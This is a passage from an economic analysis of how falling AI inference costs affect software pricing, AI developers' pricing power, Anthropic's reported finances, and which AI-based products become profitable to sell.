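Some firms may be adopting metered pricing in case their customers employ fewer people and need fewer seats. Wilkinson thinks Salesforce's interest in charging for outcomes is partly a response to this threat. According to Frontier, Gartner estimated that AI agents could put up to $234 billion of spending on business applications at risk by 2030, about 20% of the projected total. Salesforce's results don't show a decline yet, though. Chief executive Marc Benioff told investors in August that seats for its sales, service and Slack products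 had all grown over the year.

The third motive is to earn more from the work that AI does, and the companies are fairly open about it. Atlassian says the value of its software "outgrows what seat count alone can capture." Benioff said Salesforce was still partly trapped in "old per user pricing models" and saw room for much more aggressive pricing. His chief operating officer, Miguel Milano, said that customers paid 60% to 80% more for the premium editions, and that only 5% of the office workers using its sales and service products had them so far.

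Salesforce's plans for outside agents are the best evidence for this motive. In October 2026, The Information's *Salesforce Customers Brace For New Fees to Use Claude in Its Apps* reported that Salesforce would require businesses to register AI agents from other suppliers, as a step toward charging each time those agents work in its software. A customer who uses Claude this way pays Anthropic for the model. Salesforce has some server costs but doesn't pay for the inference, so cheaper inference gives it no reason to drop the fee.

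Some customers' representatives objected to paying both Salesforce and Anthropic for the same work, according to The Information's *How Salesforce’s Claude ‘Tax’ Backfired With Customers*. Whether Salesforce can sustain such a fee will depend on how hard it is for those customers to move their data and daily work elsewhere.

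## Whether AI developers can keep their pricing power

Software firms save money on AI only if the companies that develop it don't keep the saving for themselves. TechSpot's second mechanism is that developers will find this harder as AI gets cheaper, because they will lose their pricing power, the ability to charge well above cost. How far above cost a seller can profitably charge depends on how many buyers leave when the price goes up:

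(price − cost) ÷ price = 1 ÷ price elasticity

Elasticity is the percentage of sales a developer loses when it raises its price by 1%. The most profitable price is twice the cost of supplying one more unit if the elasticity is 2, but only about 11% above that cost if the elasticity is 10.

An AI developer can lose nearly all its pricing power over an old level of performance and still earn high margins at the frontier, as long as it keeps releasing better models. Dozens of models can sort emails, so no developer can charge much more than cost for that work. But a firm that needs the best coding model may have only one or two to choose from, which lets their developers charge more.

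### How fast a new model loses its lead

The most detailed evidence on pricing power comes from the OpenRouter marketplace, where Zhang and colleagues tracked both the prices and the revenue of individual models. Their weekly data cover 358 model versions from 41 developers. A version is one fixed set of trained parameters, so its performance does not change over time. If its share of the market's revenue falls, the cause must be the other models on sale.

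A version counted as "frontier" if it was in the top tenth for capability when it appeared. Measured from its fourth week, to give customers time to adopt it, the typical frontier version lost half its revenue share within 12 weeks, three quarters within 20, and about 96% after a year. In programming, a frontier version's share of use halved in nine weeks, while in role-play, where a chatbot acts as a character, halving took about seven months. In translation, the share didn't fall.

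To find out who gained, Zhang and colleagues assumed that a version's appeal stays constant if it is at least 26 weeks old and its price hasn't changed. A fall in the combined share of these older versions then measures how much the alternatives have improved. The researchers estimated that newer versions from rival developers took about four fifths of the lost share. The developer's own newer versions took between a tenth and a third, depending on how closely they substitute for the old one. The main result holds for most choices of the minimum age, but the rivals' share of the loss drops to 53% when the minimum is a year.

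Price changes on older versions explained almost none of the loss. Developers changed posted prices in only 3.5% of the weekly observations, and on heavily used versions increases were as common as cuts. This does not rule out losses to cheaper rivals, because a rival's new model counts as a newer version even if customers chose it for its low price.

Still, capability seems to attract these buyers more than price does. A capability lead of one standard deviation, roughly what the frontier gains in a year, multiplied a version's share about 15-fold. A 10% lower price raised that share by only about 7%, which implies an elasticity of 0.7. That estimate is probably too low, because a developer facing an elasticity below 1 could increase its profit just by raising its price. The median gross margin that Zhang and colleagues observed, 73%, implies an elasticity of about 1.4.

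These estimates roughly imply that a model a year behind the frontier would need to be priced at about one-seventh of the frontier model's price to win the same share if the elasticity is 1.4, and about one-fiftieth if it is 0.7. Epoch AI's 13-fold yearly fall lies between the two, so a cheap model with last year's performance can be a serious rival to the newest one but won't necessarily win.

### Why revenue can hold up while share collapses

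A model can lose most of its market share without losing much revenue, because the market is growing so fast. The frontier versions still on sale after a year had lost about 91% of their share of use. Total spending on OpenRouter grew about twelvefold over the same period, so the typical version's revenue fell by only 8%. For example, a model with 10% of a $10 million market earns $1 million, and one with 0.8% of a $120 million market earns $960,000.

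Most models probably do worse than this, because the 8% figure excludes versions that their developers withdrew within the year, and because OpenRouter has grown faster than the largest developers. If the market had grown only as fast as those developers' total revenue, the typical version's revenue would have fallen by 67% to 78%.

OpenRouter's customers can also change models unusually easily. Most are application developers who chose the marketplace for that reason. The data excludes large companies with negotiated contracts and people using an AI developer's own chatbot. Zhang and colleagues expect large companies to switch more slowly because they have to test each new model with their own systems. The 12-week figure therefore describes the customers who switch most easily.

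A developer doesn't always lose revenue when one of its model versions does. Early in 2025, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned more than 80% of the paid revenue on OpenRouter. When Anthropic released a successor, that share fell by three quarters in four weeks, though rivals released comparable models at about the same time. Developers stay ahead longer than individual versions do. After a release put a developer ahead, its lead in capability shrank by about 40% to 50% per year, but the revenue it had gained did not measurably decline within a year.

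To keep that revenue, a developer has to keep releasing models. On the same estimates, a leading developer that stopped while its rivals continued would lose about 87% of its share in a year. Stopping would save a lot of money, though, and a new model must sell well early to recover its development cost. At a 60% gross margin, it needs annualized revenue of roughly three times that cost within about a month of launch.

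### Open-weight and Chinese models

Open-weight models limit what developers can charge for older levels of performance, because competition among hosting companies keeps the price of these models close to the cost of running them.

The best-known case is DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025 at $0.55 per million input tokens, 96% less than the $15 OpenAI charged for o1. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) argues that o1's price must have reflected market power, because nobody could profitably sell a reasoning model for $0.55 if reasoning were inherently expensive. This doesn't quite follow, because R1 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token and so may have been much cheaper to run than o1. But its release meant that buyers who wanted that kind of reasoning no longer had to pay $15.

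The market has also become less concentrated. Du estimates that OpenAI's share fell from 65% to 34% between early 2023 and early 2026. Over the same period, the sum of all firms' squared percentage shares, a standard measure of concentration, fell from 4,558 to 2,086, which is like going from about two equal firms to about five. Four firms still held 81% of the market. With that many competitors, a developer takes a risk by raising its prices, but there are few enough that each can watch the others' prices closely.

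Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the AI revenue of China's six leading AI firms at about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn together. That figure understates the Chinese firms' effect on prices, because a developer of an open-weight model may earn nothing when another company hosts it. Chinese developers also earn nothing if OpenAI cuts a price to keep a customer from switching to one of their models.

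Tabarrok argues that the leading developers' own models are getting cheaper too. This weakens one argument that open models threaten these developers, namely that customers will leave for cheap models while the developers have only expensive ones to sell. A developer with its own small, cheap model can keep those customers and is then well placed to sell them a better model later.

It doesn't protect the developer's profit on the cheap model, though. Suppose competition among hosts keeps the price of a job on an open-weight model at $1.10. A developer whose own model does the job for 60 cents can match that price and keep 50 cents. If the job also cost the developer $1.10, it would keep nothing, however much cheaper its model had become. If the $1.10 price and the 60-cent cost both fell 13-fold, the developer would still have a 45% margin, but on a price of 8.5 cents, so it would need 13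 times as many jobs to make the same profit. Tabarrok is probably right that open models won't drive the leading developers out of the cheap end of the market, but they do limit what developers can charge there.

### The price cuts of summer 2026

Easy switching should put pressure on developers' prices, and some customers do leave quickly. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) used OpenRouter data to follow new accounts at five leading developers. Between 41% and 58% of these accounts used the same developer again within twelve weeks, but only 6% to 13% were still active in the twelfth week. Many of the accounts probably belonged to people trying out a model, so the figures overstate how often established customers leave.

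In the summer of 2026, the three largest developers all changed their prices or pricing plans within a few weeks. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* describes OpenAI's and Google's changes and the price rise that Anthropic cancelled. The table adds other prices from Anthropic's rate card and product page.

| Model | Input price per million tokens | Recent change |
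|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | Fable 5.1 cost $10 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $5 | Same price as the four Opus models before it |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $5 | None |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | $2 | Anthropic cancelled a rise to $3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | $2 | Cut from $2.50 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | $0.75, rising to $1.50 on 1 January 2027 | Gemini 3.6 Flash launched at $1.50 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.20 | Cut from $1 |

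The deepest price cut was on OpenAI's cheapest model, while its flagship at the time, Sol, stayed at $5. OpenAI's most expensive model went from 5 times the price of its cheapest to 25 times. This fits a market in which developers have little pricing power over models with ordinary performance and much more over the best ones. Google's cut is temporary, so customers who build a product around its 75-cent model will pay twice as much in January unless they switch or Google extends the offer.

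The most capable AI models now face some price competition. Anthropic charges 20% less for Fable 5.2 than for the model it replaced. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem*, reports that newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have matched or slightly undercut one another's token prices.

Longer records appear to show the same split, but they are weaker evidence than the summer price lists, which show how each company priced its own range. Du found that input prices halved every 1.1 years among cheap models and every 1.55 years among mid-priced ones, with no clear trend among flagships. However, Du defined a flagship as a model that costs more than $5 per million input tokens, so a leading model launched at $4 would count as mid-priced. This makes flagship prices look steadier than they are.

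### What supports prices at the frontier

Developers with the newest models have an advantage that rivals need time to copy. Costs fall fastest just after models reach a new level of performance, and Roodman and Bye's explanation was that developers can briefly charge extra for it. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that this period lasts a few months, at least among buyers who can switch easily.

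Contracts and habit may make the advantage last longer with large companies. According to Sacra, about 11,900 customers each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026, and they accounted for 74% of its revenue. That is an average of about $2.2 million each. A company spending that much has usually built the model into its systems and trained its staff to use it. It may also have legal reasons not to switch. *Task-to-Model Optimization for Enterprise LLM Coding Assistants* (2026) advises companies that open-source replacements need a legal and export-control review before use.

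But these customers are less tied to Anthropic than their contracts might suggest. In the filing quoted by Rubio-Licht, Anthropic warns investors that its revenue is mostly consumption-based and that long-term commitments cover little of it. A customer can therefore stay with Anthropic and still send half its requests to another company.

Scarce computing capacity also holds prices up. Stewart summarized an estimate by Emberson and Jaime Sevilla that the world's capacity to produce tokens was growing three- to fourfold per year, while demand was growing about tenfold. The shortage seems to have continued. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* described demand for AI chips in November 2026 as still exceeding supply, even though capacity for running agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year. When developers already have more requests than they can serve, they have little reason to undercut each other, because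 a price cut would bring in customers they have no room for.

However, a chip shortage lets chip owners charge more, so an AI developer that rents its capacity may have to pay them much of what it earns from high prices.

### What the accounts show

Anthropic's accounts are the best test of these arguments, because the company has applied to sell shares to the public. Its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 2 November, added third-quarter results. The figures below come from Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, and TMTPost's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%*, which gives the computing costs.

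| Anthropic | April to June 2026 | July to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17 billion |
| Computing and infrastructure, share of revenue | 48% | 58% |
| Operating result | $974 million profit | $567 million loss |
| Adjusted operating margin | 19% | 15% |

The adjusted margin excludes employees' share awards and $2 billion in charges for matching their donations. Anthropic reported a net loss of $23.3 billion for the third quarter, but Sacra notes that $21.9 billion of it came from revaluing convertible notes and similar instruments. The net loss therefore has almost nothing to do with what customers pay for Claude.

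According to the filing, Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about $600 million lower because of contract discounts and price cuts that came with new models. Without them, revenue would have been about $17.6 billion, so they reduced it by roughly 3.4%. At Epoch AI's average rate, the cost of a fixed level of performance falls by 47% in a quarter.

This comparison is the clearest sign that Anthropic still has pricing power at the frontier. Most of its customers apparently bought newer models at nearly the old price instead of paying less for the same performance. But the $600 million leaves out savings by customers who switched to a cheaper Claude model, and revenue Anthropic missed because customers went elsewhere.

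Anthropic also seems to charge far more than it costs to answer requests. Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that the company spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, with less than a third going to serving customers and most of the rest to research and training new models. Computing for customers therefore cost under $3 billion, or less than about 18% of the company's $16.3 billion in revenue.

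Gross margin would be below the remaining 82%, because there are other direct costs. One is the share that cloud companies such as Amazon keep of the sales Anthropic makes through them. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) point out in *Anthropic, First Read* that Anthropic records these sales gross, so if a customer pays $100 and the cloud company keeps $20, Anthropic's revenue is $100 and the $20 is an expense.

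Before Anthropic published its accounts, PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, estimated Anthropic's second-quarter gross margin at about 44%. That now looks low, because even if all of Anthropic's computing spending that quarter had gone to serving customers, 52% of revenue would have been left for other direct costs and profit. PitchBook also calculated that Anthropic's $965 billion valuation requires a gross margin of 40% to 50% and 2030 revenue of at least $345 billion. The revenue is a much bigger assumption than the margin, which seems within reach.

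So the losses come mostly from research on the next model, not from selling the current one. This also affects whether investors are subsidizing AI prices. Anthropic's customers more than cover the cost of their own requests, and investors pay for research that current sales can't fully cover. But if Anthropic stopped that research, its models would soon lose their lead and it couldn't keep its prices. Zhang and colleagues calculated that in 2025 neither OpenAI nor Anthropic earned enough after inference costs to offset the falling value of its models, although OpenAI did if its inference for free users is left out.

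The chip shortage can reduce an AI developer's margin even when its prices barely change, as it did at Anthropic. About $5 billion of the company's third-quarter computing came from short-term deals, which cost much more than its long-term ones.

Anthropic's growth slowed too, from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. One commentator, Mowshowitz (2026), thinks in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the main reason was that Anthropic's models had become less impressive in practice compared with OpenAI's, though he also mentions a possible summer lull. If he is right, the slowdown fits the OpenRouter data, in which developers lose business to better models more than to price cuts.

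Less is known about OpenAI's finances. *An update on AI's most important number* (Josh You and Lynette Bye, 2026) puts its annualized revenue at more than $40 billion in August 2026, up from $13 billion in August 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*, the company had committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026. OpenAI is therefore probably spending more on computing than it earns, whereas Anthropic spends a little over half its revenue on computing. But outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI sells inference at a profit without knowing how much of its computing serves paying customers.

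Fast revenue growth alone doesn't show that AI developers have pricing power. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue rose from about $30 billion a year at the start of 2026 to $105 billion a year in August, but their margins could have fallen over that period if customers were buying enough extra tokens.

Pricing power could weaken quickly if the shortage of capacity ended. Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing, and about half of that falls due before the end of 2030. It will owe the money regardless of demand. A developer that has already paid for chips does better to sell time on them at a low price than to leave them idle, and several developers in that position at once would probably start a price war. Software firms would benefit from the lower prices, at least until a supplier ran out of money.

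### Buying from a company that is also a rival

A software firm's bargaining position depends mostly on whether its product needs a frontier model. If several models can do the work, the firm can ask for discounts and switch providers if refused, so it should get most of the savings from falling AI costs. If only the newest model will do, the firm will pay about the same price per token for each new generation, with perhaps a modest reduction like the one on Fable 5.2.

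A firm that uses AI models needs to be able to change them. Zhang and colleagues found that developers stop serving a version after a median of 16 months, so even a firm that never switches by choice will eventually have to. *Task-to-Model Optimization for Enterprise LLM Coding Assistants* recommends that buyers include each discount's expiry date in their forecasts, along with a case in which the discount ends before any cheaper model is ready.

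A software firm is in a more awkward position when its supplier sells a competing product. Anthropic sells Claude models to companies that make coding assistants, and it also sells its own assistant, Claude Code. Suppose a software firm charges $60 a month for an assistant and pays $40 for inference and $15 for everything else, leaving $5. If the developer's computing costs are 18% of its list price, the same inference costs it about $7. With the same $15 in other costs, the developer could sell a similar assistant for $45 and keep about $23, while the software firm would lose $10 on each customer at that price.

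Scarce capacity makes this less attractive. If the developer can sell all its inference anyway, using computing for its own assistant means giving up a $40 sale to someone else. It would earn $33 from selling the inference but only $23 from selling the assistant at $45, so undercutting its customer would cost it $10 a month. The developer might still do it to win users early, and will be more tempted to as capacity becomes easier to find.

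The software firm's best protection is an alternative supplier. If an open-weight model could do the same work for $10, the firm could match the $45 price and keep $20, nearly as much as the developer. A firm whose customers insist on the newest model lacks this option and depends on a supplier that can both raise the firm's costs and compete for its customers.

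## Which software products become worth selling

Cheaper inference could also make it profitable to sell software that nobody sells today. TechSpot expects capable models to become affordable for everyday use. The argument's last premise, that inference cost is the main thing holding some products back, is true. But for many other products, inference is already so cheap that something else must be the obstacle.

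### How long a product has to wait

A task is worth selling when:

value of a completed task > (inference cost per attempt ÷ success rate) + checking and other costs per completed task

The value is the most a customer would pay. It can't be much higher than the cost of the customer's best alternative, which is often hiring somebody. The checking costs include failed attempts, because somebody has to check those too.

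Subtracting the checking and other costs from the value gives the most a firm can afford to spend on inference per completed task. If inference costs more than that today and gets 47% cheaper each quarter, the wait is:

quarters to wait = ln(present cost ÷ affordable cost) ÷ 0.635

The divisor, 0.635, is the quarterly fall in the natural logarithm of the cost, or −ln(0.53). If the cost fell 32% per quarter, the divisor would be 0.386.

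If a task is worth 50 cents to the customer but costs $5 in inference, inference has to get ten times cheaper for the seller to break even, assuming no other costs. The table shows how long that takes at three rates of decline, and how much longer it takes when a person has to check the work.

| Checking cost per task | Affordable inference | Wait at 47% per quarter | Wait at 32% per quarter | Wait at 0.51 log points per year |
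|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 cents | 3.6 quarters | 6 quarters | 4.5 years |
| 25 cents | 25 cents | 4.7 quarters | 7.8 quarters | 5.9 years |
| 40 cents | 10 cents | 6.2 quarters | 10.1 quarters | 7.7 years |
| 50 cents or more | Nothing | Never | Never | Never |

The 32% rate applies to AI abilities that are two years old. Zhu's rate for posted token prices is the slowest, and it probably understates how fast costs fall for a firm that keeps switching to the cheapest adequate model.

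A firm can start building a product before it can afford the inference. If the product takes three quarters to build and costs fall 47% per quarter, the firm can start when inference costs 6.7 times what it can afford. But if costs fall only 32% per quarter, inference will still cost about twice what the firm can afford at launch. Because costs fall in jumps, a launch date calculated from a steady rate of decline could be wrong by several months.

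### Reading and checking in bulk

Cost most clearly holds back projects that involve many items, each worth very little. CatalystNeuro, for example, wanted to measure how often scientists reuse datasets from DANDI, a public archive of neuroscience data. This required a model to read about 10,000 papers and decide whether each one reused the data. The work cost a little over $100 in August 2026, or about a cent per paper. At March prices, it would have cost several thousand dollars, and the company could have afforded to have the model read only a sample.

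However, cost was the obstacle for only a few months. A year earlier, no model was good enough at any price. The project is also research rather than a product, although a firm could presumably sell a similar service to other archives.

Companies with large archives of contracts might buy something like this. If one document in 10,000 contains a forgotten clause worth $50 to the company, reading a document is worth half a cent on average. At the 11.2 cents per request in the earlier example, the service would lose money on nearly every document. The cost would take about five quarters to fall to half a cent if it dropped 47% a quarter, and about eight if it dropped 32%. A firm could avoid much of that wait by first using an ordinary keyword search to discard documents that obviously don't matter.

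In other documented cases, inference was already cheap. Kerner (2026), in *Cohere Parse 5 loses the benchmark on points*, described a small model that Cohere sells for converting scanned documents into structured text. *IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026) used three models to label pairs of texts from accounting standards and companies' financial statements. *Large language model-enabled automated data extraction for concrete materials informatics* (2026) used GPT-4o to collect data from 278 publications about concrete. *LLMs Can Assist with Proposal Selection at Large User Facilities* (2025) used a model to rank proposals for experiments at SNS, a neutron research facility, by comparing them in pairs.

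| Task | AI cost | Estimated human cost |
|---|---|---|
| Convert one page with Parse 5 | 0.15 cents | Not stated |
| Label one accounting pair with three models | At least 0.3 cents | Not stated |
| Check one paper for reused data | About 1 cent | Not stated |
| Extract the data from one concrete publication | $1.17 | $7.20 |
| Rank 70 research proposals | About $11 | About $3,840 |

The model needs 2,415 comparisons to rank 70 proposals, at 0.46 cents each, or about $11 in total. Human review costs about $55 per proposal, or about $3,850 for all 70. If inference became 13 times cheaper, the facility would save about another $10. A facility that still relies on human reviewers must have reasons other than the price of inference, such as wanting experts to be accountable for the decision.

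The $1.17 for the concrete publications covers only tokens, not the time a researcher would spend checking the data. At $20 an hour, the rate used for the human estimate, 18 minutes of checking per publication would cancel the whole saving.

Cohere sells Parse 5 partly on its low price. In the company's own tests, it scored close to the top for accuracy but behind GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Kerner writes that businesses have struggled with tools that either lose the structure of a document or cost too much at scale. But at Cohere's price, a million pages cost $1,500, so a customer with that many pages will probably care more about mistakes in the tables than about a further price cut.

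Bulk checking can still be profitable when it requires people, as long as they look only at the exceptions. *Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications* (2025) describes a system that compares an applicant's invoice with the rest of the paperwork. If the invoice lists a different brand of solar panel, the system flags it for a person to confirm the details. If each human check costs $2 and 5% of invoices have a mismatch, checking just the mismatches lowers the average cost per invoice from $2 to 10 cents. The system also has to catch nearly all real mismatches, because nobody looks at the invoices it passes.

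### Features that run all the time

Some AI features run without waiting for a request. Code completion, which suggests the next few words as a programmer types, is one that already sells. GitHub still includes it in Copilot's monthly price, so it presumably costs little to run.

A feature that needs a general-purpose model can be much more expensive. An email assistant that rereads recent messages once a minute, using 4,000 input tokens and 100 output tokens each time, would cost about $194 per month at Claude Haiku 4.5's list price, far too much for a $10 subscription. After a year, it would cost about $15 per month if prices fell at Epoch AI's average rate, or $41 at the rate for older abilities. But if the assistant ran only when a new message arrived, 50 times a day, it would cost less than $7 per month today. A firm with an idea like this should redesign the product before it waits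 for prices to fall.

A background feature can also be too slow to be practical. *Cost-Aware Hierarchical Multi-Agent Ransomware Detection and Family Attribution* (2026) tested a system that detects ransomware, which is malicious software that locks a victim's files and demands payment. The researchers added a language model to review some of the decisions, and the system used it in 31% of 12,439 cases. This roughly doubled the average cost of analysis but raised F1, a measure of accuracy that counts both missed attacks and false alarms, by only 0.004.

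The reviewer also made the system much slower. 95% of decisions took under a quarter of a second without it, but the slowest 5% took almost 23 seconds or more once it was added, which could give an attack time to do damage. Even if inference were free, the reviewer would still cause this delay and add almost no accuracy.

### Free and advertising-funded tools

Free tools are sensitive to inference costs because each user brings in so little money. An advertisement that pays $5 per 1,000 views earns half a cent per view. If a tool shows one advertisement with every answer, and an answer costs 1.4 cents as in the earlier Claude Haiku example, inference has to get 2.8 times cheaper before the advertising covers it. That would take about five months if costs fall 47% a quarter, or about eight months at 32%. Covering the service's other costs would take longer.

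Many free plans carry no advertising and exist to attract paying customers. If one free user in 50 eventually subscribes and brings in $300 of profit, each free user is worth $6 on average. If inference costs $2 per user per month, the firm can support a free user for three months before losing money. After a 13-fold fall in that cost, it could do so for more than three years.

Canva's delayed AI features show that the cost of serving users can constrain a product. Free tools also benefit from the current pattern of price cuts, since they rarely need the best model. PYMNTS compares the AI market with broadband, where cheaper basic connections brought more people online than improvements to the fastest ones did. The comparison seems reasonable for simple AI tools, except that broadband customers paid for their connections, while a company offering a free tool needs another source of revenue.

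### Models on the user's own device

If a model runs on the customer's computer, the customer supplies the hardware and electricity, and the software firm pays nothing for inference. This makes a one-time price or flat subscription much safer, because a customer who uses the program all day costs the firm no more than one who rarely opens it.

According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025), the best open models that can run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier. Epoch AI describes models that run on a personal computer as accessible to billions of people. The market for a product that needs a good graphics card is probably much smaller, because many office laptops don't have one.

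The year's delay also weakens the financial case for on-device models. At Epoch AI's average rate of decline, if a feature costs $10 per user per month on the best cloud model today, the same performance should cost about 80 cents in the cloud a year from now. By the time the feature can run on the user's computer, the firm would save much less by moving it there.

On-device models are most useful when something other than price keeps a customer from using the cloud. A law firm may refuse to send its clients' documents to another company, and an engineer on a ship may have no reliable internet connection. Better small models can make products for these customers possible even if cloud inference is practically free.

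### Long agent tasks

*From Code to Requirements* (Agrawal, Das and colleagues, 2026) describes a deployment where cost was not a problem, even though long agent jobs use so many tokens that they might seem to have the most to gain from cheaper inference. Seven agents study an undocumented business program and write down what it does, including the rules it follows. A company needs this information before it can safely replace an old system.

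The agents took just under nine minutes per service (a separate part of the company's software) and used 7 cents of inference at a Claude Haiku model's price. They used only about 48,000 tokens on average because ordinary code-analysis programs did most of the searching. A person then spent an hour reviewing the results, at a labor cost of $58, over 800 times the cost of the inference.

Agrawal and colleagues use a model to estimate that people would need 117 hours per service to do the same work, at a cost of almost $6,800. However, their total for the whole program implies nearly 2,000 hours per service. They work for Cognizant, an IT services company with an interest in the result. But even if people needed only ten hours per service, the agents would be much cheaper.

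For longer jobs, the success rate can matter more than the price of tokens. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete a 40-step job only 13% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds 67% of the time. If each attempt costs $4, this improvement cuts the average cost of a successful job from about $31 to $6, roughly the same reduction as two and a half quarters of 47% price falls. These figures assume that one mistake ruins the job and that mistakes are independent. Real agents can sometimes notice and fix their errors, but a small gain in reliability can still be enough to make an agent worth selling.

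### The price of trust

In the comment on Roodman and Bye's article, Mira called the cost of completed work the "price of trust." This cost can fall more slowly than the cost of answers, as it does for the 50-cent task. At first, the task takes $5 of inference and 40 cents of checking, for a total of $5.40. If inference costs fall 47% per quarter, the total falls nearly sevenfold in the first year, to about 79 cents, but less than twofold in the second, to 43 cents. Only 3 cents of that is inference, so further falls in inference costs can save at most 3 cents.

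Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, built an economic theory around this difference. In their model, the cost of automating a task falls as computing power and knowledge grow, while the cost of verifying the result depends on human time:

cost to verify = expert's wage × time until the truth is known ÷ expert's experience

Checking a result can take anywhere from a moment, when a programmer compiles code, to years, when an investor waits to learn whether a recommendation was good. Experienced people lower the cost of checking by judging results sooner, although they also charge more. Catalini and colleagues think the first popular AI products produced text, images and short pieces of code because users can check these in seconds.

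The theory describes the problem well but doesn't prove that checking will stay expensive. Catalini and colleagues count any check that a machine can measure, such as a software test, as part of the automated work, so the remaining work is expensive to verify partly by definition. A firm can lower its checking costs by writing better tests or by showing the reviewer the exact passage that supports each answer. If this reduced the cost of checking in the 50-cent example from 40 cents to 25 cents, the product would become viable about one and a half quarters sooner, assuming AI costs fall 47% a quarter.

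Cheaper inference might also make more automatic checking affordable, with one model reviewing another's work or one model answering several times and taking a vote. Erol and colleagues found that voting and asking a model to revise its own answers rarely improved results enough to justify the cost. They tested models from 2024 and early 2025, and these methods become easier to justify as inference gets cheaper. But Catalini and colleagues warn that running two models more often won't reveal errors that both consistently miss.

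Checking only a sample of results saves money if the mistakes that get through cost less than the skipped checks. Checking one result in ten would cut a firm's checking cost from 40 cents per task to 4. But if 2% of the results are wrong and each mistake costs $20, the unchecked results add 36 cents of expected losses per task. The total is 40 cents again, so the firm saves nothing, assuming that a full check catches every mistake. Sampling works better for a product that labels holiday photographs, where a mistake costs almost nothing.

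### Products that cheap inference does not rescue

Some products are too unreliable to sell even when each attempt costs only a few cents. *HALLMARK* (2026) tests language models that check whether the citations in a document are real. Each check costs cents, and letting the model use tools makes it two to five times as expensive without a proportional gain in accuracy. The checks are worth running only in a narrow range of cases, because false alarms outnumber real problems when most citations are genuine.

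In a hypothetical batch of 1,000 citations, 10 are fabricated. A model catches nine of them but also flags 99 genuine ones. If the model costs 2 cents per citation and a person spends $1 investigating each flag, each fabricated citation found costs about $14. A 13-fold fall in inference costs would lower that to about $12. If 200 citations were fabricated and the model had the same detection and false-alarm rates, each one found would cost only $1.56. The checker could therefore be useful to an editor screening suspicious papers but a poor product for a publisher whose papers contain few fabricated citations.

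Liability for rare mistakes can cost more than inference. If a contract-review service charges $3 per document and must pay $5,000 for a serious mistake in one document out of 1,000, claims will cost it an average of $5 per document. It would lose money even if inference were free, but reducing the error rate to one in 5,000 would cut the average claims cost to $1. The service could refuse to accept liability, but the customer would then bear the risk and probably pay less. Catalini and colleagues expect companies to compete on their ability to insure AI results, and they worry that firms will sell unchecked work when somebody else bears the losses.

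Other products lack the data they need. The agents in Agrawal and colleagues' study can't find a business rule that is in a database they don't read or that appears only when the program runs, however many tokens they use. If the data is confidential, the customer may be able to run an open-weight model on its own computers, which the study's system allows. If another software company controls the data, it can charge for access however cheap inference gets, as Salesforce plans to do for outside agents.

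A product can also be cheap, accurate and legal without anybody wanting it. Stewart reported an estimate by Jason Li of Epoch AI that the AI chips shipped through 2027 could run 30 to 170 million agents at once on frontier models, or almost 2 billion on cheap ones. Stewart calls the demand for so many agents an open question. The current shortage of computing doesn't mean customers want an agent running constantly in every program they own. A daily summary that its user never reads has no value, so an agent that writes one won't be worth selling however far the price of inference falls.

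## Whether the software market grows, shrinks or changes hands

Cheaper AI helps established software firms by lowering the cost of running AI features, which is the cost Epoch AI's 47% figure refers to. But AI that writes code also makes software cheaper to produce, so these firms can lose customers to new rivals or to tools the customers build themselves.

### Cheaper to run and cheaper to write

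Suppose a startup spends $10 million writing a rival to an established program and earns $500 in total from each customer. It needs 20,000 customers to recover its investment. If coding agents cut the development cost to $2 million, it needs only 4,000. More startups can then afford to compete, and some can serve trades that were too small to have their own software.

Customers can use the same coding agents to write their own software. In another hypothetical case, a company with 200 employees pays $50 per seat per month for a program, or $600,000 over five years. Writing its own version would cost $600,000 in programmers' time, or $150,000 with coding agents, including $20,000 for inference. With or without agents, the company would then spend $100,000 a year on security fixes, support and changes.

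| Option | Development | Upkeep for five years | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the program | – | – | $600,000 |
| Build with programmers alone | $600,000 | $500,000 | $1,100,000 |
| Build with coding agents | $150,000 | $500,000 | $650,000 |
| The same, with inference 13 times cheaper | $131,500 | $500,000 | $631,500 |
| Build with better agents that also halve the upkeep | $150,000 | $250,000 | $400,000 |

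Cheaper inference alone doesn't make building the better choice here, because most of the money goes to people. Building would be the better choice if agents could do half of the upkeep. So the threat of customers writing their own software probably depends more on what coding agents can do than on token prices.

### When lower prices raise total spending

Whether total spending on AI rises or falls as AI gets cheaper depends on the price elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly use responds to price. A single developer can face a high elasticity because its customers can switch to a rival. Across the whole market, extra use has to come from work that nobody gave to AI before. If the elasticity is constant, the effect on spending is:

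new spending ÷ old spending = (old price ÷ new price)^(elasticity − 1)

The table applies this to one year at Epoch AI's average rate, a 12.7-fold fall before rounding.

| Elasticity | Growth in use | Total spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.6-fold | Falls to 28% |
| 0.8 | 7.6-fold | Falls to 60% |
| 1 | 12.7-fold | Stays the same |
| 1.2 | 21-fold | Rises 1.7-fold |
| 1.5 | 45-fold | Rises 3.6-fold |

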